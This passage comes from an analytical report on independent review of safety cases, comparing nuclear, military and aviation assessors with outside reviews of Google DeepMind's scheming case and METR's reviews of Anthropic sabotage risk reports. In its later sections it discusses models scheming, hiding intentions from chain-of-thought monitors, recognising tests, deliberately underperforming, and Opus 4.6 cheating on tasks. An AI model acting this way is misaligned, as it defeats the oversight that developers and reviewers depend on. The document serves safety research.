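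A signed record can still be false or incomplete. Suppose that a model succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts. A batch of 200 independent attempts then has about a 13 per cent chance of containing no successes. If the developer runs five batches and publishes only the best, the chance that the published batch contains no successes rises to about 51 per cent, even though every log in it is genuine. To prevent this, the developer could commit to a numbered list of tests before running any of them, so that a missing result would be obvious. An outside reviewer would still have to check that the developer hadn't run other tests privately before choosing the list.

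A reviewer may also doubt that the events in a log ever happened, and a replayable test lets them check. The developer saves the model version, instructions, tools and random numbers used in each attempt, and the reviewer runs it again. Exact replay can be difficult because small rounding differences between computers can change one word of a model's output, and everything after that word may then differ. The reviewer may have to repeat the whole set of attempts and compare success rates, which gives weaker confirmation of any single log but provides new evidence about the model.

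Replay requires access to the model, so most people would still rely on the few who have it. Publishing the tests would let more people examine their design, but the developer could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make a good score weaker evidence.

Rerunning a test also repeats its faults. If the practice networks were harder to break into than real ones, they will be just as hard the second time. If the model recognised the test and held back, it will probably hold back again, and the reviewer will get the same reassuring result as the developer.

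## Independent safety assessors in nuclear power, defence and aviation

In older safety-critical industries, the few people with access to a system and its records often include an independent safety assessor. The assessor is a person or organisation that did not build the system and examines its safety case before someone else decides whether to accept it. A British reactor, a British military aircraft and an American airliner all went through some form of independent check, but two of those checks failed and people died.

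### What an assessor does

The assessor usually receives the safety case, the requirements, the design documents, the test reports and a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what the developer has done about it. Redoing all of this work would take almost as much effort as doing it the first time, so the assessor repeats only part of it. They might draw up their own list of hazards before looking at the developer's, recalculate the most important figures, trace a sample of hazards through to the evidence, and watch some of the tests.

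The assessor then writes up the problems and recommends whether to accept the case. The report may go to the developer, the customer or a regulator. If it goes only to the project's manager, its only reader is the person with the most reason to play down the problems. The developer often pays for the assessment, which can influence the findings.

Some standards grade how independent the assessor must be. ISO 26262, the international standard for safety-related electronics in road vehicles, sorts hazards into four levels, A to D, by how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well a driver could control it. It also has four grades of independence, and the last column below shows which hazard level requires each grade for a full safety assessment.

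| Grade | Who does the check | Hazard level |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | The check is only recommended, but whoever does it must not be the author | B |
| I1 | Someone other than the author | None (used for narrower reviews) |
| I2 | Someone outside the author's team, with a different direct superior | C |
| I3 | Someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product | D |

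These grades measure only the assessor's organisational separation from the designers. Even at I3, the assessor can work for the same company as the designers. The adviser on the Nimrod aircraft worked for a different company from the manufacturer, so on this measure the adviser was more independent than the standard requires for the most dangerous faults in a car.

### The software at Sizewell B

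The Independent reported during Sizewell B's construction that the plant, on the Suffolk coast, was the first British reactor with a computerised primary safety system. The system monitors signals such as temperature and the flow of neutrons, and shuts the reactor down if they go beyond set limits. Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* shows four separate channels, called guardlines, feeding into a vote. This protects against a broken sensor, but not against a mistake in software that all four channels share. The program was 100,000 lines long, according to The Independent.

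Welbourne's *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* explains how reliable a nuclear plant's protection system has to be. Regulators typically want less than one release of radioactive material in a million years. Some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can happen up to ten times a year, so the protection system may fail at most once in ten million of these events. Testing alone can't demonstrate that, because engineers would need about 30 million consecutive tests without a failure for 95 per cent confidence, which would take 57 years at one test a minute.

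Welbourne thinks nobody can justify claiming that a single system fails less often than once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, because human errors in its requirements, design or operation can disable every channel at once. The solution is to add a second system of a different kind. If one system fails once in 10,000 demands and the other once in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in ten million demands. If 1 per cent of the first system's failures also disable the second, both fail about once in a million demands, roughly ten times as often as if the failures were independent. Similarly, a second reviewer adds less protection if both reviewers share a blind spot.

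Sizewell B had a second protection system that used no computers. But in 1989 a minister told Parliament that it would protect only against the "less unlikely" faults, while the computerised system would protect against all faults (Hansard, 1989). Rare faults need less reliable protection. If a fault happens once in 100 years and the software fails once in 10,000 demands, the two coincide once in a million years. But if the second system doesn't cover that fault, protection against it depends on the software being as reliable as its designers claim.

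Canadian regulators had already faced a similar problem at the Darlington plant near Toronto, where both safety systems used computers. When the work was well advanced, the regulators questioned whether it was accurate and complete, and asked for much more evidence. The engineers had to restate the requirements in formal logic, analyse the code and run about 10,000 simulated shutdowns, all of which succeeded. If the simulations resembled real demands for a shutdown, they support a failure rate below about 3 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. Welbourne understood the claimed rate for each system to be about 1 in 10,000, so the tests supported most, but not all, of the claim.

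The British regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), learned from Darlington. It would not let the operator, Nuclear Electric, load fuel until it had approved the safety case for the complete protection system (Hansard, 1990). *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) explains the "special case procedure" that NII inspectors developed for software. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the NII wanted to see excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from the prototype onwards.

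The production evidence showed whether the supplier had used good methods and followed them. The independent assessment was a search for mistakes in the product itself. Each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses, because a careful team can still write a bad program, and an outside team can miss a mistake that careful work would have prevented. According to Welbourne, the NII required reviews of the documents and the code, an independent assessment with responses to its findings, and an analysis of the code.

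The outside examination included a static analysis, which studies a program without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes this work, which used a set of tools called MALPAS. The tools work out mathematically what a piece of code does with every possible input, so that analysts can compare the code's behaviour with the specification. Suppose the specification calls for a shutdown at 350 degrees or more, but the programmer wrote "more than 350". Tests at 349 and 351 degrees would both pass. A static analysis would show that the code and the specification differ at exactly 350, but it would not show whether 350 was the right limit.

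The analysts also needed to know that the reactor would run the program they had studied. Engineers write source code, which another program translates into machine instructions, and the translation can introduce errors. Ward cites a 1992 paper by two Nuclear Electric engineers on demonstrating that the contents of the memory chips matched the source code. Such a demonstration serves a similar purpose to hashing an AI model.

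A British Computer Society task force published an open letter saying that it was "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in such a long program. The task force made seven recommendations and suggested upgrading the system that used no computers. The government's advisory committee on nuclear safety also worried that the software would contain undetected design faults and that the backup was too weak. About 300 people sent pre-printed postcards to the responsible department.

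According to Hansard (1993), the NII had replied by March 1993 that it was already addressing any safety issues the letter raised, and Nuclear Electric had decided that the protection system needed no changes. Neither reply explained to outsiders why the critics were wrong. But the NII had published its requirements for the software, so outsiders could see what standard it was applying. By contrast, readers of the abc papers never learned how the journal's referees had dealt with the main objection.

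The NII eventually allowed the reactor to start, and it has produced electricity since the mid-1990s. The NII had evidence about how the supplier wrote the program, a separate examination of the result, and a second system for the more common faults, so it could accept the case without believing that the software was perfect. The years of operation since then add little evidence about the software's reliability. Even if the reactor needed to shut down ten times a year, it would take 3,000 years to observe the 30,000 successes that would support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

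British regulators still use this approach. In its current guide, *Computer Based Safety Systems*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for evidence of good production and for independent measures to build confidence. At Hinkley Point C, a newer plant, an outside check with MALPAS must take place before fuel is loaded, according to AtkinsRéalis (2020), which is doing the work. The company expected this to be the largest formal proof completed with MALPAS, which had also been used at Sizewell B and at Temelín in the Czech Republic. A weakness in MALPAS could therefore affect the analyses at all three plants, and because AtkinsRéalis has exclusive rights to the software, another assessor would need different tools to find it.

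### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed and reached an air pipe that was very hot. The pipe had been there since about 1969, and modifications in about 1979 and 1989 increased the danger. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave examined the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

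The Nimrod already had a safety case, finished 18 months before the fire. According to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*, it took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. BAE Systems, which had inherited the design from the original manufacturer, did the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

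*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's executive summary, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including the one involving the hot pipe. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

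The person QinetiQ sent to the crucial meeting had not been properly briefed and asked no intelligent questions. QinetiQ later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. Checking only ten hazards at random could have revealed the problem, because the chance that none of them was open was less than 1 per cent.

The MOD team did not read the reports carefully either. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and had not properly appointed an independent adviser to audit the case. When it assessed the remaining hazards itself, it classed the hot pipe as "Tolerable". Neither the two companies nor the MOD had properly assessed the most important hazard in the case.

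Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. A duct on another Nimrod ruptured in November 2004, while they were still preparing the safety case, and the review says this should have been a "wake up call". An AI company could make the same mistake with a model that its customers had used for months without an obvious disaster.

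Readers may also take a signature to mean more than it does. Under an MOD procedure, to "agree" a safety document means to agree that it fairly represents the situation "within the scope of knowledge of the signatory", so agreement from someone who has read nothing provides almost no assurance.

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep safety cases but change who wrote them. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) repeats his recommendations that the services or their regulator should write the cases, and that the people who fly and maintain the aircraft should have a major role. The crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part in the original safety case, and few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename the documents "Risk Cases", because they should describe how people manage risks and not assume that a system is safe.

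Haddon-Cave recommended short documents in plain language, each backed by a single register of risks. This would make a case easier for a board to read. But if the regulator writes the case, someone else would have to judge it independently, and Haddon-Cave had complained that auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process and ignore the substance. In December 2009 the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including one for an independent airworthiness authority, according to a statement by Haddon-Cave (2009).

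### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a more fuel-efficient version of an airliner that regulators first certified in 1967. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved it in March 2017. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Both accidents involved MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when it seemed to be pointing too high. The first two safety issues in the FAA's review (FAA, 2021) are that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and that MCAS could reset and repeat its command. One faulty sensor could therefore make the software push the nose down repeatedly.

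The FAA asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), to examine how the FAA had certified the 737 MAX's flight control system. The panel's chair came from outside the FAA, and the FAA staff on it had not worked on certifying the MAX. The panel met for a total of four weeks and spent two weeks reviewing documents that Boeing held. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents its findings, along with recommendations that did not need every member's agreement.

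US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private individuals. For the MAX, the FAA delegated a large share of the approvals to a unit of Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf. An FAA office checked the remaining items and supervised the unit. JATR points out that most aviation authorities delegate work like this, and that delegation does not make aircraft unsafe if the authority supervises it well.

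In this case, the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and was too little involved to judge for itself whether Boeing's proposed work on the software was adequate. JATR thinks staff shortages may have kept specialists out of the project, and some engineers in the FAA office had limited knowledge of important technical areas. The panel also heard of signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees acting for the FAA.

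Boeing also changed MCAS during the project, from a relatively benign system for tight turns at high speed to a much more aggressive one that also worked at low speeds. It did not update some of the certification documents to reflect this, or consistently update its safety assessment.

Other gaps made the change harder to notice. None of the documents submitted to the FAA evaluated MCAS as one complete function, and the information was scattered across many of them. During certification, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board responsible for pilot training was not fully aware of what the software did and could not properly assess what training pilots needed. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would react immediately to the unusual force on the controls by adjusting the tail, but the crews in the two accidents did not respond that way.

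A code analysis like the one at Sizewell B would probably not have prevented the crashes. MCAS did what its designers had specified, so the analysts would have found that the program matched the specification. Someone needed to assess how a wrong sensor reading would affect the whole aircraft, including its pilots. The rules did not require this, because they let Boeing limit the assessment to the parts it had changed and the areas those changes affected. JATR found that the FAA had followed the rule on changed designs and that the rule did not adequately cover interactions between systems.

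JATR's members recommended that the FAA learn of all design assumptions and changes, hire enough experienced engineers, and let the Boeing staff who act on its behalf speak to FAA engineers without fear of punishment. They also wanted manufacturers to have safety teams independent of the designers, with the authority to influence the design.

### Expertise, information and independence

| | Sizewell B | Nimrod | 737 MAX |
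|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the checking | The regulator and outside analysts | QinetiQ and the MOD project team | The FAA and Boeing staff acting for it |
| What they did themselves | Reviewed documents and analysed the code | Attended meetings; the MOD team classified the remaining hazards | The FAA checked items it had not delegated |
| What they took on trust | The code analysis took the specification as given | BAE Systems' work on the hazards | Boeing's account of MCAS and its assumptions about pilots |
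| Main weakness | Nobody could measure how rarely the software would fail | Nobody read the reports properly | The FAA lacked information and staff, and Boeing's staff lacked independence |

QinetiQ was a separate company with access to the reports, but it signed without opening them. BAE Systems hid how much was unfinished, which explains part of QinetiQ's failure, and a lack of expertise could explain why an adviser underestimated a particular fire risk. Neither explains why QinetiQ left the reports unopened. Haddon-Cave describes its approach as "fundamentally lax and compliant", which suggests that it was formally independent but did not act independently.

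The Boeing staff who did certification work on the FAA's behalf for the 737 MAX were closer to the design than the FAA was, but they were not independent, because their employer wanted the aircraft certified. The FAA could refuse to certify it, but did not know enough about MCAS to see a reason to. The FAA needed Boeing to tell it about the changes and enough specialists to understand them, and more independence would not have provided either.

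The NII did better on both counts. It could stop Nuclear Electric from loading fuel, just as the FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, but it also had people outside the supplier's team examine the code. Such an examination requires a finished product and an assessor with the time and tools to check it. The NII also made its demands while the plant was still being built, whereas the MOD commissioned its safety case for an aircraft that had been flying for three decades.

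The comparison is somewhat unfair, because investigators examined Nimrod and the 737 MAX closely after people had died. Nothing similar happened at Sizewell B, and much of what outsiders know about its software review comes from people who took part in it. Welbourne's former employer helped to review the system, and AtkinsRéalis sells the kind of analysis it describes. An investigation as thorough as Haddon-Cave's might have found problems at Sizewell B too.

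An assessor can limit what readers take on trust by saying what it did not assess, as JATR did in its review. The FAA had asked the panel to consider whether the design was suitable for maintenance, but nobody on the panel had the necessary expertise. The panel said so, gave no opinion, and recommended a separate study. If QinetiQ had said just as plainly that it had not read the reports, its signature could not have reassured anyone at the MOD.

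## How outside reviewers have examined AI safety cases

Outside reviewers have judged a few of AI developers' safety arguments step by step. One group analyzed a safety case by Google DeepMind, working mostly from a published paper. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, reviewed three arguments by Anthropic with access to confidential material. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion all three times, but in the most recent review it found that Anthropic's argument did not support it.

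### Google DeepMind's argument

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They argued that their model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not cause severe harm inside the company even if it had such goals, and did not try to show that it lacked them.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety case as an argument in two parts. The first is a theory that a model needs two abilities to scheme harmfully. It must match the most skilled humans at getting round oversight unnoticed (stealth), and it must know enough about itself and its surroundings to tell, for example, when people are testing it (situational awareness). The second part is a set of test results, which Google DeepMind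 used to argue that the model lacked the abilities the theory requires.

If a schemer needs both abilities, the developer only has to show that one is missing. Testing for both gives some protection against a bad test, much as the second protection system did at Sizewell B. But the two sets of tests may not be independent, because a model that deliberately did badly on one would probably do the same on the other. And if a model can cause severe harm without these abilities, neither set of tests rules the harm out.

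### How the reviewers worked

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method under which a case should leave no credible doubt that could change its conclusion. Robin Bloomfield, who developed the method with John Rushby, co-wrote the review.

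After studying the method, each team member read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody just followed the others. Together, these notes contained many of the problems the team later worked out in detail, and Barrett and colleagues say the more experienced members spotted more of them. At the end, the team compared its findings with the notes and found a few points it had never followed up. One was that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when a model might manage it some of the time.

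The team then had difficulty establishing what the case was claiming. According to the main diagram, the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the paper's abstract describes it as "almost certainly incapable", and much of the text covers only harm through scheming. Google DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties.

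The case covers "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. They also could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory that software might give it. A model that only answers researchers' questions has far fewer ways to cause harm than one that can change the code behind Gmail.

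To judge how strong the evidence needed to be, the team worked out its own risk pathways, or ways the model could end up causing severe harm. Some lead to harm directly, for example through a cyberattack. Others weaken the company's defences first. A model might sabotage a safety system that a later model then exploits, or employees might come to rely on AI so much that they stop checking its work. This overreliance requires no scheming by the model, so the theory about stealth doesn't cover it.

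The reviewers then rated how critical the case was, using the three factors from the car safety standard ISO 26262. Severe harm, possible use across Google and uncertain oversight pointed to a high rating. In an older industry, such a rating would call for a list of hazards, targets for reducing each risk and an estimate of the risk that remains. Google DeepMind had described three kinds of sabotage informally but had not published the rest.

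The team then searched for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument. Two members each took one branch of the argument, questioned every step and then criticised each other's work. They marked the doubts, including some that Google DeepMind had itself raised, on a diagram of the case. The company had said that its case should hold for the near future despite the doubts it had raised, but it had not estimated the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable.

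Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case is inadequate. In one, the team criticized the reliance on tests, partly because Google DeepMind had not proved that the model performed as well as it could on them. In another, it criticized the comparison between overseeing an AI model and overseeing an employee, since a model can work faster than an employee and produce more than people can read, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. In the third, it argued that tests of a finished model are never enough for a high-stakes decision without evidence about how the company built and manages the model. Feakins and colleagues made a similar complaint.

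### The premises that lacked evidence

The theory that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm rests on Google DeepMind's claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause such harm. If that is true, a model under similar oversight would have to be better than almost any human at avoiding detection.

Barrett and colleagues offer two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both incidents, someone made a change through a privileged channel without any stealth, and the ordinary checks failed to stop it.

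The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so Google DeepMind could reply that they show little about whether a deliberate saboteur would get caught. But the premise doesn't mention intent, the claim in the diagram covers severe harm of any kind, and a saboteur could make a harmful change look like an honest mistake. The examples weaken the premise, but they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have found a change that did enough damage and got past the checks.

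The evidence for the premise was thin even without the counterexamples. Google DeepMind labelled it "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat model, case study or data, only a short paragraph saying that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. For the claim that a schemer needs at least basic situational awareness, Google DeepMind cited two papers and labelled the evidence "expert consensus". The reviewers thought these papers showed at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that severe harm requires it.

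The test results were stronger evidence, but only for narrow claims. The reviewers thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's own tasks, and weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness.

To get these ratings, two members used confirmation theory, judging whether a result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Goldman applies the same test to a second expert's agreement. The members found that the method made them look at the evidence from several angles, but that the outputs "were not directly useful". The probabilities were highly subjective, and the tests overlapped, so nobody could simply multiply the results. A more precise calculation would also not have settled the main disagreement, which was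 about whether the tasks resembled real use.

### What limited contact cost

The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind. Before they started, Phuong clarified what the top-level claim was supposed to mean, and near the end the company could comment on a draft. The main text of the review reports no reply to the criticisms.

This created a lot of work for the team, which had to build a system model, a list of risk pathways and a criticality rating that Google DeepMind may already have had. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early, because of problems they found almost immediately, and asked for the missing documents before continuing. Some of their objections might also have disappeared. For example, a single email could have settled whether "internal deployment" meant the whole of Google.

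Barrett and colleagues also never found out whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but it may have been only a research exercise. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision and, to counter the developer's bias, set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy. If the case was only research, their complaints about missing engineering documents are rather harsh, but their complaints about unsupported premises still apply, because such premises weaken a research paper too. They attribute the gaps to the state of the field and praise Google DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticize.

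### METR's first review of Anthropic

Anthropic worked much more closely with its reviewer. In October 2025 the company published a pilot report on whether its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, meaning actions of their own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. They called the document a risk report because it estimated the size of the risk without claiming that the risk met a level fixed in advance. The report was also a rehearsal. According to Anthropic (2025), the models had not reached the capability level at which its safety policy would require one.

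The report covers nine ways a model could commit sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of its successors. It also claims more generally that Opus 4 is unreliable at long, complex tasks, can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during them, and is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), over about two months the reviewers received the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to judge how well the model could work on its own.

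They also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that their assessment would depend on. One was that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model penalised for this may learn to leave such intentions out, and people who monitor its reasoning may then be wrongly reassured. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it may not have been, and revised parts of the report.

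METR also tried to verify the checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen their employer's answers. It managed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One employee can't know everything about how a company trained a model, so this is weak evidence that the answers were right. The request for details was a better check, because it made Anthropic investigate something it had not looked at closely.

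METR agreed that the risk was very low and thought the evidence, taken together, was rigorous enough to support this. It only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. Anthropic had argued that a model bad at hiding its reasoning on complex tasks would have revealed a deceptive motive somewhere. METR replied that keeping quiet about a motive might not be a complex task, and that the model could have learned to do it without reasoning about it in writing. The model might also have recognised Anthropic's tests as tests without saying so in its written reasoning, which would make its good behaviour less informative. METR still thought serious sabotage unlikely, because of the model's limited abilities and experience with earlier models.

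An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had addressed many of the earlier objections by then, though some of the issues in the published version were new. Bowman and colleagues write that the review also led to changes in training, intended to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. They do not endorse every concern the reviewers raised, and they do not list all their disagreements in the announcement.

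A company can correct a report without fixing the process that caused the mistake. A later post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, claims that Anthropic kept making this kind of error with the chain of thought. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report did not depend much on being able to monitor that reasoning.

### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

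On 11 February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a sabotage risk report on a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. The conclusion was again that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time the report made four general claims:

- Anthropic's training methods were relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals.
- Its tests had found no evidence of such goals.
- The model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests.
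- Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning would make ambitious sabotage very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the report's overall conclusion but raises two major objections. The reviewers received the five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of another internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

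One objection is that Anthropic's tests may have missed bad behaviour. The model could probably recognise many of the artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected its behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed, along with some they had caught. While measuring how well the models handled long tasks, it found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, although its methods for finding cheating were not identical for the two models. None of the examples was severe, but they suggested that there might be others nobody had found. METR therefore rated itself "Uncertain" on the claim that the model couldn't hide dangerous goals.

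The other objection is that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better software and tools around it. Five had originally given a more worrying answer, but Anthropic followed up with them and then counted all five as not believing this. METR did not think that such a survey would reliably detect a dangerous new ability.

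Anthropic's private answers to METR resolved some of the smaller issues. In one answer, Anthropic described problems with an experiment on whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, and said the model's real performance was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained mistakes nobody had caught.

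METR sent its draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report six days later. After reviewing the new version, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main way a model might acquire dangerous goals, although other stages of training could also produce them. METR went from mostly agreeing with the claim about training methods to fully agreeing. Both major objections remained, as did the "Uncertain" rating. Anthropic could clarify its reasoning in six days, but answering those objections would have taken new experiments.

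METR (2026) also acknowledges that some of its confidence came from outside the report, because the public had by then been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic demonstration of new abilities. This is reasonable evidence about the model's abilities, since many users were trying to get as much out of it as they could. It is weaker evidence about hidden goals, because a model that was waiting for a better opportunity would also cause no incidents. A developer also can't use this kind of evidence to decide whether to release a model, since it only becomes available after release.

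### The argument that did not support its conclusion

In May 2026 METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. If an AI model could do all the work of researchers, it might speed up the development of more powerful AI or of weapons so much that no one could respond in time.

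Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because it could not replace the company's entry-level researchers. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, so it concluded that the model could not automate those either. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the claim that it could not replace entry-level researchers depended mainly on the survey of 16 employees.

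This time Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of how it had followed up with participants, an internal review, and some results from monitoring whether its research was speeding up. METR also used what it had learned from the earlier review. METR had no complaint about much of this extra material, and some of it was evidence of lower risk.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds fault with almost every step of Anthropic's employee survey. On the key question, the lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all 16 had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the model would soon be able to replace a researcher, Anthropic would still have reported that none of them believed it. The survey's title and introduction also told employees that the company would use it to rule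 a danger level in or out, and a heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR would have doubted the answers even to a neutral survey, because its own trials with software developers had made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work.

The later steps had gaps too. Anthropic did not explicitly argue that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity. It also considered only full automation, but progress could still accelerate dramatically if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the research direction.

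METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but METR agreed with the conclusion anyway. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the original report.

METR wrote two versions of this review. The original covers the report as Anthropic first published it, and the updated one allows for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic had written that no survey participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five employees it followed up with had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, so it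 removed one significant issue and one minor one from the updated version. METR still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, because the corrections would make the description of the survey more accurate but would not improve the survey itself.

### Three different verdicts

After any of these reviews, a developer could say that independent experts had "reviewed and agreed with" its report. That might mean that the experts believe the conclusion, think the argument supports it, or only looked for errors and found none. A reviewer can do any one of these without the others.

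In the May review, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it rated as "Uncertain" Anthropic's claim that the model's inability to fully automate research was enough to establish that the risk was low.

| Review | Did the reviewers accept the conclusion? | Did they think the argument supported it? | Significant issues, first and last versions |
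|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues on Google DeepMind | They gave no verdict | No, not for a high-stakes deployment | Not counted this way |
| METR, October 2025 | Yes | Yes, with reservations | 6, then 3 |
| METR, February and March 2026 | Yes | Only in part | 8, then 6 |
| METR, May 2026 | Yes | No | 5, then 4 |

METR's labels make the verdicts easier to confuse. It calls an issue "critical" only if the issue makes METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion, so a serious hole in the argument does not count as critical if METR believes the conclusion for some other reason. METR has never used the label in its reviews of Anthropic, which a reader might mistake for a finding that the arguments had no serious holes. In May it wrote that, without its outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical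 if the answers hadn't been good enough.

A review that finds no errors is reassuring only to the extent that the reviewer had the information and expertise to find them. In March, METR wrote that all five employees whose survey answers were worrying had changed them after Anthropic followed up. Two months later, with more detail about the survey, it reported that one of the five had never directly answered. METR had read Anthropic's public account carefully and criticised the follow-up, but it could not have found this mistake without the extra information. Reviewers may also lack expertise. METR says it did not look deeply into whether AI research is a good early warning for other fields, because it doesn't know enough about areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons.

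In the Opus 4.6 reviews, METR marked several issues as resolved by correspondence because Anthropic had explained something that was not in its report. This closed some gaps in the argument for METR, but not for members of the public, who could read only the report. They can reasonably be more confident in Anthropic's claims because METR was satisfied, but they are relying on METR's endorsement rather than on the argument.

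The May review was good news for a board deciding only about Opus 4.6, because such a board mostly needs to know whether the conclusion is true. But a company is likely to reuse its method on the next model. Suppose it runs the same survey on a much more capable model, again reports that no participant thinks the model could replace a researcher, and has to decide before anyone outside has used it. METR's criticism of the survey would still apply, but its agreement about Opus 4.6 would not help, because that agreement depended on months of public use.

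A safety case's conclusion can be false even when reviewers find the argument well supported. If the model deliberately underperformed during the tests and nobody had reason to suspect it, the reviewers could be right that the evidence looked strong even though the model was dangerous.

### Reviewing an argument or building a new one

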